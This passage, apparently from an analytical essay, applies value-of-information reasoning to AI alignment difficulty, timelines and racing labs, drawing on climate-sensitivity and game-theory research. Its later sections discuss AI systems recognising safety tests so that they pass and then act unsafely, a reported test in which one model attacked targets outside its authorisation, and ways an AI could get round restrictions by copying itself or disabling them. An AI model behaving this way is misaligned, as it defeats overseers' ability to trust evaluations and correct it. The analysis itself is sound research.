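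Newer work has not settled the question. Zhao and Zhang (2026), in *Finite-Response Complementarity in Fluctuation Constraints on Climate Sensitivity*, give an estimate centred on 3.00°C, close to the middle of the IPCC's range. *Earth's GHG sensitivity likely higher than thought, worsening climate risks, warns report* (Carbon Pulse, 2026) describes a study that points to a higher value. Sentman, Dunne and colleagues, in *Quantifying equilibrium climate sensitivity to atmospheric chemistry and composition representations*, found that a model's climate sensitivity depends partly on how it represents atmospheric chemistry, especially stratospheric ozone.

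### Why high values are hard to rule out

Roe and Baker (2007), in *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, explained the slow progress with a short formula. Without feedbacks, a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the Earth by about 1.2°C. But warming sets off further changes. For example, it melts ice, and the darker surface underneath absorbs more sunlight. If f is the share of the total warming that comes from such feedbacks, then

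climate sensitivity = 1.2°C / (1 − f)

The climate models that Roe and Baker drew on suggest an f of about 0.65, with a standard deviation of 0.13. An f of 0.65 gives a climate sensitivity of 3.4°C, while one standard deviation lower gives 2.5°C and one higher gives 5.5°C. Raising f by one standard deviation therefore changes climate sensitivity about twice as much as lowering it by the same amount, which stretches the upper end of the range.

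Roe and Baker concluded that foreseeable scientific progress would not narrow the range of climate sensitivity estimates much. Hannart et al. (2009) replied that, within the same simple framework, reducing uncertainty about feedbacks reduces uncertainty about climate sensitivity almost proportionally. The table shows what the formula implies if f has a mean of 0.65 and scientists halve its standard deviation.

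| Standard deviation of f | Middle half of the distribution | Chance of 4.5–8°C | Chance of more than 8°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.5–5.6°C | 18% | 16% |
| 0.1 | 2.9–4.2°C | 18% | 2% |

Halving the uncertainty about f narrows the middle of the distribution by more than half, as Hannart et al. would expect. But it does not change the chance of a value between 4.5 and 8°C, just above the range the IPCC then gave, and Roe and Baker were most interested in that region. (A quarter of the 16 percent comes from values of f of 1 or more, which would mean endless warming and are physically impossible.) Whether halving the uncertainty would help a government depends on which of these temperatures would change its policy. Roe and Armour (2011) revisited the assumptions behind the stretched upper end because other researchers had also questioned them.

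### Picking out the signal

Scientists can also learn about climate sensitivity by watching temperatures rise, but the weather makes some years warmer and others cooler regardless of carbon dioxide levels. *Learning and Climate Feedbacks* (Kelly and Tan, 2013) reviews the economic research on how long this learning takes. David Kelly and Charles Kolstad simulated a planner who is unsure how much heat the ocean can absorb and updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule each year, and she needed about 90 years to find out. They also found that she learns more slowly if she cuts emissions, because there is then less warming to measure.

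Leach, in *The Climate Change Learning Curve*, found that learning may take thousands of years if both how strongly temperature responds to carbon dioxide and how long random warm spells tend to last are uncertain. The planner can explain a run of hot decades by raising either estimate, so the data do little to separate the two.

How quickly scientists can learn climate sensitivity depends on its true value. *Learning Climate Sensitivity from Future Observations, Fast and Slow* (2025) simulated future measurements of surface temperature and ocean heat. Scientists may be able to establish that sensitivity is low by the end of the century, but if it is high, even 80 more years of measurements would not give them an efficient estimate. They can learn the transient climate response much sooner. This is the warming after 70 years in which carbon dioxide rises by 1 percent a year, and its central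 estimate has little bias by 2100 whatever the true value is.

A planner may not need a precise answer, though. Kelly and Tan's planner takes 50 to 100 years to learn climate sensitivity to within 5 percent, but she can rule out values more than 1.5°C above her average estimate after about 17 years in expectation, and in less than a decade if the true value is moderate. Ordinary temperatures are evidence against extreme sensitivity, so she does not have to wait a long time to see whether a disaster happens.

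Ruling out the extreme values is nearly all that matters for her policy. If she could learn nothing, she would keep today's emissions 38 percent lower than if she were certain of the average value, as insurance against severe warming. Because she can learn, she keeps them only 19 percent lower. After about 16 years, she is still quite unsure of the true value, but her emissions are typically close to what they would be if she knew it, so resolving the remaining uncertainty has almost no VOI.

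This result depends on a very simple climate model with one uncertain parameter, and Leach showed how much a second one can slow learning. Economists had disagreed about whether learning would come in time to help. Martin Weitzman argued that greenhouse gases are so hard to remove that bad news would come too late to act on, while William Nordhaus argued that severe warming would show up within 50 years and leave time to respond. Kelly and Tan's model mostly supports Nordhaus. Even if climate sensitivity is as high as 5°C, the planner's emissions come within 1 percent of the ideal level after 14 years, and she then spends decades making up for her early excess emissions.

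### What the answer would be worth

In *What is the Value of Scientific Knowledge?*, Nordhaus and Popp (1996) used the PRICE model, which adds probabilities to earlier models of the economics of global warming. They estimated that resolving the uncertainties a year sooner would be worth $1.5 billion to $2 billion. The published version (Nordhaus and Popp, 1997) gave $1 billion to $2 billion. Three quarters of the value came from knowing how much damage climate change will do and how much it costs to cut emissions. The remaining quarter came from everything else, including the physics of the climate.

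Cambridge Judge Business School's *The value of climate change research* (2015) reports much larger estimates by Chris Hope. He used PAGE09, a model of the economic cost of climate change that American government agencies use. Hope estimated that halving a range of 1 to 2.8°C for the transient climate response would be worth $10.3 trillion if governments could use the result to adjust emissions by 2020, and $9.7 trillion if they could do so only by 2030.

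By Hope's figures, each year of delay costs about $60 billion, at least 30 times Nordhaus and Popp's estimate, even though Hope considers only half the uncertainty about one quantity and they consider all the uncertain quantities in their model. Serious estimates of the value of climate research can differ this much because they depend on a model's assumptions about damages, costs and how much weight to give the future. An estimate of the value of knowing how hard alignment is would depend on assumptions that researchers have had far less chance to check.

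Hope calls the transient climate response the physical quantity that contributes most to uncertainty about the impacts of climate change. His calculation also includes the emissions that governments would choose with and without the information, which matters because contributing to uncertainty would not alone make the quantity valuable to learn. He acknowledges that the trillions are available only if governments change their emissions when they get the result.

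Cooke et al. (2015) argue that the timing of information matters, using a proposed satellite system called CLARREO as their example. More accurate instruments would need fewer years of data to establish how fast the Earth is warming. Governments could then tighten their policies sooner if warming turned out to be fast, or avoid expensive measures they didn't need if it turned out to be slow. The instruments would be worth less if the policies were already in place or the emissions were already in the air.

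The funder's decision about timelines shows how quickly information loses value when it arrives late. Perfect information was worth 3 points to her because it might lead her to save her money. Suppose she spends a fifth of her remaining money each year while she waits, and the good her money does is proportional to the amount. If the answer takes three years, she has only 51 percent of her money left to redirect, so the answer is worth about 1.5 points. If it takes ten years, it is worth about 0.3.

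### When evidence leads away from the truth

New technical information can also move scientists' beliefs away from the right answer over time, which Michael Oppenheimer, Brian O'Neill and Mort Webster call negative learning. One of their examples is the ozone layer. By the early 1980s, improved models and lower emissions had reduced the projected ozone loss to 2 to 4 percent at the emissions of the time, which supported governments that preferred to wait and learn. Scientists then discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica. The models had left out chemical reactions on the surfaces of particles because researchers had assumed these reactions were too slow to matter.

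Oppenheimer and his co-authors also simulated negative learning about climate sensitivity. In their simulation, once the Earth has warmed by more than 1°C, a further feedback sets in that eventually adds 40 percent to the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The planner, who doesn't know about this feedback, compares the observed temperature with her model every decade from 2000 to 2040 and updates by Bayes' rule. Unless the true climate sensitivity is extremely high, she becomes increasingly confident of a value that is too high, because she has no other way to explain the extra warming. Her forecasts of future temperatures are nevertheless too low, because the hidden feedback grows in a different way. Her forecasts for 100 years ahead have larger errors in 2080 than in 2000.

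She therefore cuts emissions too little, at an expected cost of $1.1 trillion in 1995 dollars. If the hidden feedback cools the Earth instead, she cuts emissions too much, at an expected cost of only $10 billion. These figures compare her with someone who knew about the feedback from the start. They do not show that ignoring the temperature data would have been better, since her inflated estimate of climate sensitivity makes up for part of what her model leaves out.

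Good's theorem does not protect her, because it concerns only what she expects by her own probabilities. She gives the hidden feedback a probability of zero, and no amount of data can raise that. Evidence usually makes an overconfident prior less harmful, but if the prior excludes the truth, evidence may just lead her to the least bad of her wrong explanations.

### How far the comparison holds

Alignment difficulty resembles climate sensitivity in how it affects decisions. If either is low, modest precautions are enough, but if either is high, people need to act well before they see the worst effects. They may learn which is true only after making irreversible choices. Building more capable AI, like emitting more carbon dioxide, produces both evidence and risk.

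Kelly and Tan's finding offers some hope for alignment, since a company may only need to rule out the possibility that its methods will fail completely, rather than learn exactly how hard the problem is. But Kelly and Tan's planner learns quickly because moderate and extreme climate sensitivity would lead to different temperatures within a few years. If unsafe AI systems behave well until they are capable enough to resist correction, today's systems would behave the same whether alignment is easy or hard, and no amount of observing their behaviour would help the company learn which is true.

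Roe and Baker's formula fits takeoff speed better than alignment difficulty. Suppose each unit of progress in AI helps researchers make a further f units. Total progress is then 1/(1 − f) units for each initial unit, so an f of 0.5 doubles progress and an f of 0.8 multiplies it by five. A small disagreement about how much AI helps with research can become a large disagreement about takeoff speed. An f of 1 or more is physically impossible in the climate, but nobody has shown that AI research couldn't sustain one for a while.

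The comparison is weakest on what people are measuring. Climate sensitivity is a property of one planet. It may vary somewhat as the pattern of warming changes, but a measurement from 1990 is still useful in 2026. Alignment difficulty depends on which systems developers build, how they train them and how capable the systems become. A company might show that its methods work on one kind of system and then switch to another, for which the old evidence is much less relevant. Developers can also choose to build systems that are easier to align, a choice climate scientists don't have.

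Alignment researchers have some other advantages. They can train a model many times with small changes, run it on thousands of tasks in a day and examine its internal workings, while climate scientists have one Earth and must wait for each year's data. But climate scientists can study ice ages and other past climates, and alignment researchers have no past superintelligent AI to study.

In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask whether science could detect this kind of danger. They consider the hypothesis that almost any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. Nobody should test this directly unless they are already confident that it is false. Gathering even indirect evidence usually requires building powerful AI, which increases the risk of extinction if the hypothesis is true.

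The alternative is a theoretical model, so Kovarik and colleagues work out what such a model would have to include. They start from a common argument for the hypothesis. People cannot specify their values perfectly, a powerful AI with an imperfect goal has reason to take apart its surroundings for resources, humans depend on those surroundings, and the AI can get around any restrictions. To evaluate this argument, a model has to meet several conditions:

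- It cannot treat "help" and "harm" as ready-made actions, because the difficulty of defining them is part of the argument.
- The AI must be able to modify or dismantle almost anything in it.
- Some outcomes must represent human extinction.
- The AI must have at least one way round its restrictions, such as acting through other agents, copying itself, disabling the restrictions or doing something its designers did not foresee.
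- Its designers must have tried to make it a reasonably accurate picture of the real problem.

A boat-racing game fails as a model of extinction risk because crashing the boat does not represent the end of humanity. A perfect simulation of the world would meet every condition, but no team of experts could find the best strategy in it and prove it was the best. Meeting each condition makes a model more realistic but harder to analyse. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that human extinction from AI could be a real danger that existing scientific methods cannot demonstrate.

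They take no position on whether the hypothesis is true, and it concerns arbitrarily powerful AI, which may never exist. They also think researchers could make progress by dividing the problem into parts and studying each in a simpler model. But if they are right about the whole problem, perfect information about alignment difficulty could be enormously valuable while the best available study is worth very little, because there might be no safe experiment that would settle the question.

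### Systems that can recognise a test

An AI system may behave differently during a test if it can tell that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. An artificial scenario or a task that looks like a known benchmark could reveal the test. A system with this ability could pass a safety test and still behave unsafely in use. Climate scientists do not face this problem, because measuring the Earth's temperature does not change how it warms.

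Suppose the funder is again choosing between technical research and governance work. Technical research is 5 points better if alignment is easy and 4 points worse if it is hard, so governance work is better when the probability of "hard" is above 5/9, or about 56 percent. She puts it at 60 percent and plans to fund governance work. A laboratory then offers her the result of a safety test on a new system for free.

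If alignment is easy, the system has a 95 percent chance of passing the test. If alignment is hard, it has a 20 percent chance of passing, unless it recognises the test, which raises the chance to 95 percent. The last column shows the results if the funder wrongly assumes the system never recognises the test.

| Chance that the system recognises the test if alignment is hard | Probability that alignment is hard after a pass | Value of the test if she allows for recognition | Average gain if she ignores it |
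|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24% | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| 50% | 48% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 90% | 58% | 0 | −0.2 |

In the last row, a pass should hardly change her mind. If she ignores the possibility that the system recognises the test, she believes a pass has lowered the probability of "hard" to 24 percent, and she switches to technical research. She calculates that the test is worth 1.42 points, but on average it leaves her 0.2 points worse off. More tests of the same kind would not correct her mistake, since a system that recognises one test will probably recognise the next. Each pass would make her more confident for the wrong reason, as each decade of data did for the climate planner.

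Finding out how often systems recognise tests therefore has a value of its own. If the funder thinks the rate is equally likely to be 0 or 90 percent, the safety test is worth 0.61 points to her. If she learned the rate before seeing the result, she would ignore a pass when the rate was 90 percent, and the test would be worth 0.71 points on average. The extra 0.1 points is the value to her of knowing whether she can trust the test.

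The same doubt applies to OpenAI's test in which GPT-6 Astra, unlike GPT-5.6 Sol, never attacked targets outside its authorisation. The result is good evidence that Astra is safer if both models were equally likely to recognise the test. But if Astra is better at recognising tests, that could explain some or all of the improvement, and we can't tell how much from the result alone.

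## When information makes a race more dangerous

Unlike the funder choosing between technical research and governance work, an AI developer has to consider how its rivals will react to what it learns, because their plans depend partly on what they think it knows.

Good's theorem, that free information never lowers the expected payoff, applies to a single decision maker, who can always ignore what she learns. A developer could also ignore a forecast, but it cannot make its rivals do the same or convince them that it has ignored the forecast itself. Free and accurate information can therefore have a negative VOI for everyone who receives it.

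### A forecast that prevents insurance

Suppose one farmer's land yields 100 bushels in a wet year and nothing in a dry one, while her neighbour's land does the reverse. Wet and dry years are equally likely. If they agree to share before anyone knows the weather, each is certain of 50 bushels. If a perfect forecast comes out first, the farmer who is about to have a good year has no reason to share, and the other gets nothing. Hirshleifer (1971) pointed out in *The Private and Social Value of Information* that risk-averse people in this position would pay a forecaster to keep quiet until they had agreed to share.

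If the farmers could use the forecast to plant a better crop, they would have to weigh that gain against the lost insurance. *The Two Faces of Information* sets out the conditions under which the lost insurance outweighs the gain, so that even free and precise public information does harm.

Hirshleifer also found that a forecast can be very valuable to one person and worthless to the group. In his numerical example, all the traders are alike and nobody can change what they produce. A public forecast leaves everyone's expected utility at 9.54. If only one trader learned the answer, her expected utility would be 10.21, or 10.88 if she also speculated, and her gain would come from the other traders.

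### Two labs that don't know who is ahead

A race adds the danger that people will act recklessly on what they learn. Suppose two labs are racing to build a powerful AI system. One is ahead, but each thinks it is equally likely to be ahead or behind. Each can be careful or rush. In made-up numbers, a careful winner gets 10 points and the loser gets nothing. If the winner rushed, there is a 30 percent chance of a disaster in which both labs lose 10 points. If the lab that is behind rushes and the leader is careful, the lab that is behind wins 40 percent of the time. In every other case, the leader wins.

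A lab that rushes and wins expects 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 points. If the other lab is careful, a lab that doesn't know its position expects 5 points from being careful too. Rushing would earn it 4 points if it leads and 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 if it lags, an average of 2.8. So both labs are careful, and there is no risk of disaster.

Now suppose someone announces which lab leads. The laggard is sure to lose if it is careful, so it rushes and expects 1.6 points. The leader stays careful and expects 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 3 = 4.8 points, compared with 4 if it rushed too. The risk of disaster is now 0.4 × 0.3 = 12 percent, and the average payoff is 3.2. Before the announcement, either lab would have given up as much as 1.8 points to prevent it.

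If only one lab learns the answer, the result depends on whether its rival finds out that it knows.

| What the labs know | Expected payoffs | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Neither knows who leads | 5 and 5 | 0 |
| One knows, and its rival doesn't suspect | 5.8 and 2.4 | 6% |
| One knows, and its rival is aware that it knows | 0.9 and 2.8 | 21% |
| Both know | 3.2 each on average | 12% |

A lab that secretly learns whether it is ahead is careful if it leads and rushes if it lags, which earns it 5.8 points on average. Its unsuspecting rival stays careful and averages only 2.4. But a rival that knows the lab has this information expects the lab to rush whenever the rival is ahead. Being careful is then worth 2.4 points to the rival and rushing is worth 2.8, so it rushes, and the informed lab's payoff falls to 0.9. The information is therefore worth 0.8 points to the lab if it can hide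 that it has it, and −4.1 if its rival knows.

An unreliable announcement of which lab is behind can do more harm than a perfect one. A lab rushes only if it is more than about 79 percent sure that it is behind, so an announcement that is right less often than that changes nothing. If the announcement is right 80 percent of the time, the lab named as behind rushes, but one time in five that lab is actually the leader and is certain to win. The risk of disaster is then 15.6 percent, compared with 12 percent if the announcement is always right.

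### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) studies this problem with any number of teams and any level of safety. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, defined as capability minus safety, builds the first powerful AI. That team succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

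A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − e if another team succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between the teams. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, differences in capability matter more than cutting corners.

The model has three information conditions. In each, the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing its own level of safety:

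- **No information.** No team knows any capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth se. But the team also adds a risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. These balance when s = μ/(en), or the teams choose full safety if that is more than 1.
- **Private information.** Each team knows its own capability x and chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Weaker teams take more risk.
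- **Public information.** Everyone knows every capability. The leading team chooses s = Δ/e, up to 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. With that much safety, it is just fast enough that the second team gains nothing by cutting corners to overtake it.

For two teams, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Enmity | μ | No information | Private information | Public information |
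|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 5% | 12% |

The race is always safest when the teams have no information. At the highest enmity, public information is never safer than private information, and for μ above 1 it is more dangerous. With private information, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. With public information, a disaster is likely whenever the top two teams are close, which happens more often than all the teams being weak.

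Armstrong and colleagues call this a "curse of too much information". In the fourth row, however, where enmity is lower and capability matters less, public information is safer than private. A second-placed team that doesn't much mind losing won't chase the leader, so a leader that knows it is ahead can be careful even if its lead is small. Lower enmity reduces the risk in all three conditions, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could achieve it by sharing discoveries, agreeing on aims or merging. They also warn that keeping capabilities secret could damage the trust such agreements need.

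The safest condition may no longer be available. The paper compared it to AI research in 2013, when organisations knew their own resources but not how hard AI was to build or which methods would lead to it. Today's leading developers know much more about their own position, so the choice is mostly between private and public information.

### When a small lead decides the race

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the model. The better score no longer always wins. If k₁ and k₂ are two states' scores, the first wins with probability

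e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant, not enmity. The decisiveness m measures how much a lead matters. At m = 0, each side has an even chance of winning, whatever the lead. At m = 6, the leader wins 65 percent of the time with a lead of 0.1 and 95 percent of the time with a lead of 0.5.

Revealing capabilities can reduce competition if states discover they are far apart, because the laggard has little chance of catching up by cutting corners. But if they discover they are close, they cut corners heavily, because a small gain in speed could decide the race. In the paper's main example, with an enmity of 0.9 and μ = 1.44, public information is safer than private information when m is below 6 and more dangerous when m is above 6. As m grows without limit, the model turns into the one in *Racing to the Precipice*, whose formulas give a risk of about 49 percent in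 this example whether information is public or private, so the extra danger from openness almost disappears.

More information about rivals is therefore most likely to raise the risk when they are close, when they strongly dislike losing to each other, and when a small lead is enough to win. It is more likely to lower the risk early in a technology's development, when effort produces unpredictable results. Even a wide gap may not be reassuring, since Emery-Xu and colleagues report that a larger gap makes the race more dangerous when hostility is high. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, from the same line of research, finds that a laggard holds back from a risky technology until it has caught up if the two sides are only moderately hostile, or if it is not very capable.

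Two Cold War races illustrate the two effects. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States learned that it was close behind in a race it had not treated as urgent. It tried to launch a satellite that December and failed, then succeeded in January. In the missile race, by contrast, Soviet leaders boasted about their intercontinental missiles without proving that they had them, and the US Air Force privately estimated that there could be hundreds by 1959. The United States quickly built up its own force. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had 4 missiles, compared with its own 40.

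These cases show that the mechanisms are plausible, but they can't test the model, because they were chosen as illustrations and the races differed in many other ways. In the missile case, the United States thought it was behind when it was ahead, so an accurate public count would probably have slowed the race. Albert Einstein similarly told *Newsweek* in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known Germany would fail to build one.

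### Learning about the danger instead of the rival

News about who is ahead causes all the harm in the two-lab example, but news about how dangerous it is to rush can reduce the risk. Suppose both labs know who leads but not the danger. There is a 50 percent chance that rushing is harmless and a 50 percent chance that it carries a 60 percent risk of disaster, so the average risk is 30 percent, as before. Without more information, the laggard rushes and the risk of disaster is 12 percent. If both labs learn the true danger first, the risk falls to zero, because the laggard would rather lose than take a 60 percent risk, and rushing in the other case is harmless whoever does it. The average payoff rises from 3.2 to 5, though the leader gets all the gain.

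Reassuring news about danger can do harm. If the danger is equally likely to be 40 or 70 percent, the average of 55 percent is high enough to keep the laggard careful. If the laggard learns that the danger is 40 percent, it will rush, and the risk of disaster rises from zero to 16 percent.

Results from recent models differ on whether news of higher catastrophic risk would slow a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that greater shared danger does not deter developers and makes them deploy in more situations where they expect to lose by deploying. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds that above a certain level of catastrophic risk, pausing becomes a country's best response, although in some cases both countries prefer a mutual pause but must coordinate to get one.

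The disagreement is mainly about what a rival will do. In the two-lab example, if the leader rushes, the laggard faces a 30 percent chance of disaster whether or not it rushes too, so learning that the danger is 60 percent would give it no reason to slow down. The danger affects a developer's choice only if slowing down would lower the overall risk, either directly or by leading its rival to slow down too.

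### Seeing that a rival has slowed down

Developers in a real race can watch each other and respond, while the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits for good. Racing means going at top speed, and pacing means advancing together no faster than safety research.

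Let g be the speed of safety research as a share of the firms' top speed, α the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. The firms' choices depend on the hazard, which is the rate at which disaster arrives once they are ahead of safety research:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), they cannot sustain pacing from a level start.
- Between that and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
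- Above (1 − g)α, racing is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing still is.

With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1. When the estimated hazard is between them, both firms would be better off if both paced, but neither can achieve this by slowing down on its own, because a rival that always races would take the lead. Evidence that raises their estimate of the hazard from 0.4 to 0.7 makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it.

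Information about rivals is useful here because a firm that can hide its progress until it deploys a new system can build a large lead before the other responds. Fudenberg and Koh show that, in the middle range, the firms can sustain pacing only if the delay before the other responds is short enough. With the values above, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard, their formula allows a delay about seven times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6, so an agreement needs less transparency when the technology is more dangerous. The result depends on both firms knowing the hazard and the level safety research has reached, but AI developers do not know these with any precision.

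Developers seem to see the problem in similar terms. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with this exchange and studies firms that cannot restart once they stop. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, they stop by a definite point, because each knows that the other will follow. If they find out too slowly, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

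Faster detection doesn't always help, however. The firms may also suspect each other of being a type that never stops. If they trust each other moderately, each may be willing to stop at once. With faster detection, a firm loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped, so both may wait instead. In *Racing to Ruin*, stopping at once becomes an equilibrium again only when detection gets even faster.

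An agreement can also compensate the laggard for being careful. When both labs in the example know who leads, the leader would gain 5.2 points if the laggard were careful, while the laggard would lose 1.6. Any payment between those amounts makes both better off, as long as the leader can check that the laggard is careful. *The IAEA Solution* studies agreements of this kind, in which the leader shares other discoveries and the laggard gives up one kind of technology. Some are self-enforcing, meaning neither side gains by breaking them.

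### Publishing timeline forecasts

A timeline forecast usually gives a date for the whole field, so developers can't learn from it that they are behind, though they can sometimes learn this from the supporting evidence. METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate helped to shorten the latest AI Futures forecast, and Anthropic's rivals could also learn something about their own position from it. A forecaster could publish the date and summarize the evidence without ranking developers. Given the two-lab example, an uncertain ranking may be the worst kind to publish.

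A forecast date can also change how decisive developers think the race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues warned that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress could lead states to cut corners. The surveys they cited put human-level AI decades away, but many forecasters now expect it much sooner. Their warning is a reason to publish the full range of dates and to avoid suggesting that whoever arrives first wins everything, but it isn't a reason to hide a well-supported short timeline.

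Keeping a forecast private can also be dangerous. In the two-lab example, compared with a public announcement, selling the answer to one lab halves the disaster risk if the sale stays secret but nearly doubles it if the rival finds out. The buyer gains 0.8 points from a secret sale and the rival loses 2.6, so a developer may be willing to pay for a forecast that makes the two labs worse off overall.

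Funders and governments also lose when a forecast stays private. Most of them are not in the race, and a forecast could improve their decisions, as in the earlier examples. Publication is worthwhile if those gains exceed the harm from developers' reactions, but nobody has measured those reactions. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020), a panel of experts rated research questions about AI forecasting. The question of how to handle information hazards, meaning harm from spreading true information, averaged 4.17 out of 5 for importance and 3.99 for feasibility. Both scores were above the average for all the questions, though only ten experts rated its importance and eight its feasibility.

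It is usually better to publish evidence about danger than evidence about who is ahead. The exception is reassuring evidence that might persuade a developer that is behind to rush, but withholding it would soon make people distrust the forecaster's warnings too. Comparisons between developers become more useful once they agree to slow down, because each then needs prompt proof that the others are complying. An independent inspector could provide that proof by reporting only whether each developer is within the agreed limits, without revealing how far ahead any of them is.

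## When no single probability can be given

The funder's EVPI of 3.0 points depends on her giving short timelines a probability of exactly 0.4. She might say that her evidence fits any probability from 0.2 to 0.6 equally well. Her probability would then be imprecise, meaning a set or range of probabilities used when the evidence doesn't justify a single number. Good's theorem doesn't cover imprecise probabilities, so someone who has them may want to refuse free information even if no rival could react to it.

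### Belief and plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Lohn (2026) argues that uncertainty about AI catastrophe comes mostly from ignorance and very little from randomness, because there are no past cases to count. He proposes asking experts for the usual probability, the strength of the evidence that a catastrophe will happen, and the strength of the evidence that it won't.

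He explains the idea with a six-sided die. Someone has seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. From those alone, she might put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3. But she knows of only one star among the six sides, so her "belief" in a star, which measures the evidence for it, is 1/6. Its "plausibility", which is 1 minus the evidence against it, is 4/6, because she knows of only two blank sides. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes from the three sides she hasn't seen.

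For AI, Lohn would divide an expert's judgment into certainty of catastrophe C, certainty of no catastrophe N, and ignorance I, which add up to 1. He calculates the probability of catastrophe as C/(C + N). An expert who gives a probability of 25 percent might have no ignorance, with C at 0.25 and N at 0.75. Or she might be almost entirely ignorant, with C at 0.001 and N at 0.003. The plausibility of catastrophe, C + I, is 25 percent in the first case and 99.7 percent in the second.

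Lohn applies this to the sceptics and the concerned experts in the adversarial collaboration, who put the risk at about 0.1 percent and 25 percent respectively. Both groups could have the same 0.05 percent belief in catastrophe if the sceptics had much more evidence against it and the concerned group thought nearly everything was unknown. He offers this only as a mathematical possibility, and thinks the groups' reasons suggest that their beliefs did differ.

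The results depend heavily on how an analyst converts and combines the numbers. In the expert's second case, dividing the ignorance equally between the two outcomes would give a probability of 49.9 percent instead of 25. Lohn also combines two experts who are 15 and 20 percent certain of catastrophe:

| What the rest of each expert's judgment means | Method | Combined belief | Combined plausibility |
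|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster's rule | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager's rule | 3% | 32% |

Dempster's rule discards the part of the evidence on which the experts conflict and scales up the rest, while Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance. Both treat the experts as independent sources, so combining the judgments of two experts who have read the same articles requires a different method. Lohn calls this variety of methods and results an important shortcoming.

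### The case for one number

People can give a single probability and still account for what they don't know. If the person with the die gives each unseen side a one in three chance of having a star, her probability of rolling one is 1/3. She also knows that looking at the hidden sides would give her a probability between 1/6 and 4/6, and Lohn calls these two limits belief and plausibility. Someone who knew that exactly two sides had stars would also say 1/3 but would have nothing left to learn, a difference that VOI already takes into account.

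Precise forecasts are also easier to check, since it is hard to say when a range from 0.2 to 0.6 was wrong. Lohn accepts that belief and plausibility may be less accurate than probabilities because analysts have had more practice with probabilities. But belief and plausibility might be more accurate if it is easier to judge how reliable an expert is than whether her claim is true. He doesn't expect enough catastrophes to show which approach is more accurate, and his main aim is clearer communication anyway.

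Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, defend imprecise probabilities for a different reason. They think a rational person's preferences can be incomplete. If the funder's probability were exactly at her threshold of 0.385, spending and saving would be equally good, and even the smallest bonus for saving would make saving better. If her probability is instead a range from 0.2 to 0.6, a small bonus doesn't decide between them, because spending is still better at one end of the range and saving at the other. If the range describes her preferences better, a single number would misrepresent them.

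### The funder with a range

If short timelines have probability p, the funder saves when p is below the threshold, which gives an EVPI of 8p, and spends when p is above it, which gives an EVPI of 5(1 − p).

| Probability of short timelines | Best action | EVPI | Value of a study right 80% of the time | Value of a study right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Save | 1.6 | 0.48 | 0 |
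| 0.3 | Save | 2.4 | 1.22 | 0.04 |
| 0.385 | Either | 3.08 | 1.85 | 0.62 |
| 0.4 | Spend now | 3.0 | 1.76 | 0.52 |
| 0.6 | Spend now | 2.0 | 0.64 | 0 |

Her EVPI is therefore at least 1.6 points and at most about 3.08 across her range of probabilities. The 3.0 points she calculated at a probability of 0.4 is close to the maximum.

*Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) shows that the lowest EVPI always occurs at an extreme of the set, so an analyst can find it by checking the extremes. The highest EVPI may occur between the extremes, as it does here. In Iskandar's worked example, the EVPI is at most £349 at the extremes, but its true maximum is £514. With imperfect studies, checking only the extremes can miss the value altogether. The 60 percent study is worth nothing at 0.2 or 0.6, but up to 0.62 points between them.

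### Choosing without one probability

The funder still has to spend or save, but maximizing expected value no longer gives her a single answer, so she needs another rule. Philosophers and statisticians have proposed several.

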